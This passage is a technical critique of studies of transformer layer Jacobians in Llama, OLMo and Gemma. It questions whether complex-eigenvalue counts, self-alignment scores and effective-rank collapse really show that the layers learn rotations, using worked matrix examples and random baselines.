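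The eigenvalues come from the average of the 1,000 Jacobians, and averaging can create a rotation. The matrix with rows (0, 4) and (0, 0) has only zero eigenvalues, and so does the one with rows (0, 0) and (−4, 0). Their average has rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0), which rotates vectors by a quarter-turn and doubles their length. Averaging can also hide rotations, since a quarter-turn to the left and one to the right average to zero. The eigenvalues and planes of the mean Jacobian therefore may not be those of any single passage's Jacobian.

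### Is 98% a lot?

In random matrices of these widths, 98.4% to 98.7% of eigenvalues are complex. Fernando and Guitchounts do not compare their figure of about 98% with this baseline. At exactly 98%, Llama would have about 82 real eigenvalues per layer, while a random matrix of the same size has 52 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.5. The trained layers may therefore have slightly fewer complex eigenvalues than random matrices, but "about 98%" is too rounded to be sure. Since random matrices have a similar share, the count alone is no evidence that the layers learned to rotate anything.

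The count also does not measure the size of the rotation. An eigenvalue is classed as complex if its imaginary part exceeds one millionth, so 1 + 0.00001i, which turns vectors by 0.0006 degrees, adds as much to the total as a quarter-turn.

*The Geometry of Semantic Space* (Liang, 2026) reports a similar figure for the feed-forward blocks of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. With the same threshold, 88.5% of the eigenvalues at five layers were complex. Liang first reduced each Jacobian from 1,024 dimensions to 128 with a random projection. A random 128 by 128 matrix has 93% complex eigenvalues, so 88.5% is also slightly below the random baseline.

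Such projections roughly preserve distances between vectors, but not eigenvalues. For example, the map that sends the first axis to the second, the second to the third and the third to zero has only zero eigenvalues. Projected onto the plane spanned by (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), it becomes a quarter-turn scaled by 0.71. The 88.5% therefore describes the projected matrices and may be wrong for the feed-forward blocks themselves.

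Liang argues that the complex eigenvalues keep the stream from growing too large. To test this, Liang replaced each block's output weights with the transpose of its input weights, which makes the block's Jacobian symmetric and all its eigenvalues real. The length of the final stream vector rose from 815 to 9.9 million.

Two control experiments suggest that the lack of rotation was not the main cause of the growth. Random antisymmetric output weights reduced the length to 7,680, and random symmetric ones reduced it to 23,269. Both prevented most of the growth, probably because the blocks no longer wrote along the same directions they read from. Only the threefold difference between the two lengths might be due to antisymmetry.

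### A score that does not measure rotation

Fernando and Guitchounts describe Llama's early layers as nearly pure rotations and its late layers as nearly symmetric. They base this on a score called self-alignment. They take the 64 input directions that J stretches most and the 64 matching output directions, and compute

self-alignment = ‖VᵀU‖² / 64

where the columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the output directions, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace, and about 64/4,096, or 0.016, if they are unrelated. In Llama it rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29.

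The main text gives a value of 1 for symmetric matrices and 0.016 for pure rotations. The appendix instead gives 1 for normal matrices, which include many rotations. A rotating matrix can therefore score 1. For example, suppose a 4 by 4 matrix turns the first two axes by 90 degrees and triples their length, and turns the other two by 40 degrees without stretching them. All four eigenvalues are complex. The two input directions that the matrix stretches most span the first plane, and so do the matching output directions, so the score using two directions instead of 64 is exactly 1.

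A matrix without any rotation can also have a low score. The earlier matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 2) has real eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its most stretched input lies close to the second axis and the matching output lies close to the first. Its score with one direction is 0.08, close to the average of 0.07 for Llama's first five layers. A low score therefore shows that a layer is non-normal, meaning that it reads most strongly from some directions and writes to others, but not that it rotates anything.

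### Why the late layers look symmetric

Fernando and Guitchounts also measure Henrici's departure from normality, divided by the matrix's norm so that it lies between 0 and 1. It falls from 0.91 to 0.47 through Llama's depth, which they attribute to the skip connection. The skip connection adds the identity to each layer's Jacobian, giving J = I + R, where R is the Jacobian of the layer's own computation. The ratio ‖R‖/‖J‖ falls from 0.963 to 0.518, so the identity makes up more and more of J.

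The Schur form shows that this explains nearly the whole fall. Subtracting the identity shifts the eigenvalues but leaves the couplings between them unchanged, so

departure of J = departure of R × ‖R‖ / ‖J‖

If the two pairs of figures come from the same layers, R's departure from normality is 0.91/0.963 = 0.94 in the early layers and 0.47/0.518 = 0.91 in the late ones, so the layers' own computation is almost equally non-normal in both.

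A large Gaussian matrix has a departure from normality of √½, or 0.71, because its squared eigenvalue moduli add up to half the sum of its squared entries. Llama's values for R are higher, but very unequal singular values alone could cause that. A fair baseline would keep the singular values of R and randomise its singular vectors.

The identity's share may grow because Llama normalises the stream vector before each block. Doubling the vector's length leaves the block's output almost unchanged, so it halves R. Stream vectors tend to grow with depth. In *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) found roughly exponential growth in most of the more than 30 language models they studied.

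### What training changes

The untrained OLMo has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights, so any property found in it can arise without training. The table gives the average self-alignment of J in three parts of each network.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
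| Llama, trained | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma, trained | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

In the untrained OLMo, the eigenvalues of every layer except the first form a tight cluster around 1, which means R is small. JᵀJ and JJᵀ are then both close to I + R + Rᵀ, so the leading input and output directions nearly agree, and self-alignment is close to 1 for any small R. The high self-alignment scores before training are therefore not evidence that R is symmetric.

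Training spreads OLMo's eigenvalues out, so the complex pairs rotate vectors by larger angles and change their lengths more. The complex pairs themselves don't come from training, since a random R would also produce nearly all complex pairs, though with tiny angles if R is small.

The moduli give clearer evidence of learning than the count does. In Llama's middle layers, only 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues have a modulus above 1, whereas more than half would if the eigenvalues of R filled a disc centred on zero. These layers therefore shrink most modes, so most eigenvalues of R in them must have negative real parts.

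To rotate part of the stream without stretching it, a layer also needs an R whose eigenvalues have negative real parts. For example, to turn a plane by 30 degrees, R must equal the rotation minus the identity, which has eigenvalues −0.13 ± 0.5i. The real parts are negative because the layer has to remove some of the old content as well as add the rotated version. A layer that only erases content also produces negative real parts, so they do not show that a layer rotates anything.

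### All the layers together

Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the layers' Jacobians together to estimate how a change before the first layer affects the final stream vector. They summarised the product by its effective rank, which is

exp(−Σ p log p)

where p is each squared singular value divided by the sum of them all. If all the singular values are equal, the effective rank is the number of dimensions. If one dominates, it is close to 1.

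The effective rank was 6.7 for Llama, which has 4,096 dimensions, and 5.9 for Gemma, which has 2,560. OLMo's was about 42 after training and 326 before, so most of the collapse is learned. The computation kept only the 512 largest singular values at each step, so the untrained value could not exceed 512 and may be an underestimate.

Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven directions "survive" the whole of Llama, but the effective rank measures how unequal the gains are, and it can be low even when no direction is lost. A map that stretched one direction by a factor of 138 and left the other 4,095 unchanged would also have an effective rank of 7, computed from all its singular values.

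If the combined linear map of all the layers has only a few large singular values, it can have only a few strong rotational modes, even though each layer has about 2,000 complex eigenvalue pairs. This is because the product of the k largest eigenvalue moduli cannot exceed the product of the k largest singular values (Weyl's inequality).

Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether the collapse came from the eigenvalues or from non-normality by writing each mean Jacobian in Schur form and rescaling the couplings while keeping the eigenvalues fixed. The intact values differ slightly from those above.

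| Model | Effective rank without couplings | Intact | With doubled couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

The collapse in effective rank depends on the specific pattern of the couplings. Replacing them with random matrices of the same total size raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. Giving each layer a random Schur basis, while keeping its eigenvalues and couplings, raised it to only 16.5 in Llama but to 305 in OLMo. In OLMo, the collapse therefore also depends on how the bases of different layers are aligned with each other.

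Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the couplings, not the eigenvalues, cause the collapse. That fits OLMo, where removing the couplings brings the effective rank close to its untrained value. In Llama, removing them raises the effective rank by a factor of 6.4, but only to 45 out of 4,096, which is still a severe collapse. The eigenvalues and their associated directions must produce much of the remaining collapse.

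The edited matrices also have a technical problem. Fernando and Guitchounts used the complex Schur form, in which every diagonal block is a single number, and removing the couplings from it usually makes a real matrix complex. The earlier matrix with rows (0, −4) and (1, 0), for example, becomes

(1.2i, −1.6)
(1.6, −1.2i)

This matrix still has the eigenvalues ±2i, but it sends real vectors to complex ones, which no layer can do. The real Schur form would avoid this. The couplings in both forms depend on the order of the eigenvalues, and the paper does not give that order. The edits changed the product of Jacobians but not the running model, so they do not show whether Llama's predictions depend on the couplings.

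### An eigenvalue of a map that acts once

The residual stream passes through each layer only once, but a layer's eigenvalues are still meaningful for that single step because the skip connection keeps the layer's input and output in the same coordinates. If a small change to the stream lies in a mode's write plane, the layer rotates it within that plane.

The skip connection has a less simple effect on changes of length than on eigenvalues. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the squared length of a small change δ after the layer as

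|(I + R) δ|² = |δ|² + |R δ|² + 2 δᵀR δ

The last term depends only on the symmetric part of R. If R is antisymmetric, the term is zero, so the layer lengthens every vector that it turns.

Once a different layer follows, the eigenvalues of the separate layers can be badly misleading. Citro, Petrillo and Sornette (2026), in *Chaos without Local Spectral Instability in a Kicked Oscillator*, give an example from physics. Their system is a damped oscillator that receives regular kicks, and the Jacobian from one kick to the next has the rows

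(0, 1)
(−0.9, t)

where t depends on the state and lies between −1.71 and 1.71. Whatever the value of t in this range, the eigenvalues are a complex pair with modulus 0.95, so each step by itself looks like a shrinking rotation.

If t is 1.7 at one step and −1.7 at the next, the angles are 26.4 and 153.6 degrees. Adding them would give a half-turn that shrinks every vector to 0.9 of its length. But the product of the two matrices has the real eigenvalues −4.5 and −0.18, so it has no complex pair, and it stretches vectors along one direction to 4.5 times their length.

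Citro and colleagues also took 200,000 Jacobians from a chaotic trajectory and multiplied them in different orders. A small disturbance grew by 11% per step in the original order and by 20% in random order, but shrank by 5% when they sorted the matrices by t. Reordering didn't change the eigenvalues or singular values of the individual matrices, so growth depended on whether each step stretched the same directions as the step before. Running the same test on Llama's 32 mean Jacobians would take little computation.

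Looped transformers, which apply one block many times, are better suited to eigenvalue analysis. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained small networks to decide whether a piece of evidence was positive or negative. In one network, strengthening the evidence moved a pair of eigenvalues to the unit circle at 0.9886 ± 0.1504i, which corresponds to one rotation about every 42 iterations. When the evidence was stronger still, the state could keep moving within bounds instead of settling.

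The task did not require this behaviour. Other networks with the same architecture also reached perfect accuracy, but in many of them a real eigenvalue reached 1 instead. The size of the Jacobian's antisymmetric part at rest did not separate the two groups, because their ranges overlapped.

Large looped language models also show orbits in their internal states, and *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds them in the layers within the repeated block as well. It is unclear whether the orbits help with the computation. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) raises the possibility that some are slowly decaying modes that only make the state settle later.

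### Do neighbouring layers share directions?

In an ordinary transformer, a rotation can build up over several layers only if those layers act on related planes. Fernando and Guitchounts examined a related question by comparing each layer's 64 leading output directions with the next layer's 64 leading input directions. In Llama the overlap was 0.016, equal to the chance level for unrelated directions. In the trained OLMo it was twice the chance level. With the identity removed, the overlap in OLMo rose to nearly four times the chance level and peaked in layers 6 to 14, while in Llama it stayed close to chance.

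Aubry and colleagues found more agreement between layers when they tested whether the leading singular directions of one layer's R also describe the R of other layers. This test compares input directions with input directions and output directions with output directions. In trained models, one layer's directions often described the R of other layers, especially neighbouring layers, while untrained models showed no such agreement.

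The two findings are hard to reconcile for Llama's late layers, where each layer's leading input and output directions overlap by more than half. If the next layer used similar directions, its inputs should also overlap with the previous layer's outputs. Several differences in method might explain the conflict. Aubry and colleagues used whole prompts and left out the identity, while Fernando and Guitchounts used a single token and averaged over passages.

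Aubry and colleagues also measured how straight the stream's path through the layers is. They scaled every step to length 1 and divided the number of steps by the distance from start to finish, so a straight path scores 1. The average was 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in untrained ones. A path that went once around a circle would end where it began, so its score would be infinite. The stream as a whole therefore moves less like a circle after training, although a small part of it could still rotate.

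### Following a mode through the layers

The leading singular directions can miss a rotation with a modest gain. Matched eigenvectors would test for one directly. Let r be the right eigenvector of a mode in one layer, and l′ the left eigenvector of a mode in the next, scaled to match its own right eigenvector. If the first layer leaves 2 Re(z r) in its write plane, the next layer's mode receives

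z (l′ᵀr) + z̄ (l′ᵀr̄)

where z is a complex number and the bars mark conjugates. If both modes turn the same plane in the same direction, the second term is zero and the angles add. If they turn it in opposite directions, the first term is zero and the angles subtract. Two modes of 30 degrees can therefore turn the stream by 60 degrees or leave it where it started. A list of eigenvalues cannot distinguish these cases, because by convention it shows both modes at +30 degrees.

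These overlaps need a baseline as well. If r has length 1, the length of l′ is its mode's condition number, which is often around 50 for a random matrix of 4,096 rows. Two unrelated directions in that many dimensions have an overlap of about 1/64, so l′ᵀr would typically be close to 1 even if the layers were unrelated. The same calculation for layers that are far apart would be a useful comparison.

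Fernando and Guitchounts measured how strongly the layers respond to different inputs, only one coordinate at a time. They grouped coordinates whose activity was correlated and found that coordinates linked to several groups tended to have larger effects on a layer's output. In OLMo, this held in none of the 32 layers before training, 14 at the intermediate stage and 24 after training. In Gemma, the relation was positive in 4 of 42 layers and negative in 13. A coordinate's total effect on the output does not depend on whether the layer rotates it, so a read plane would add information these measurements lack.

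Individual modes may be too unstable to follow. If the eigenvalues of R filled a disc of radius 1 like those of a random matrix, neighbours would be about 0.02 apart. With a condition number of 50, changing R by 1/5000 of its norm could move an eigenvalue that far, and the Jacobians of different passages probably differ by much more. Pairs far from the others are the best candidates for tracking from layer to layer. The rest would have to be merged into larger subspaces.
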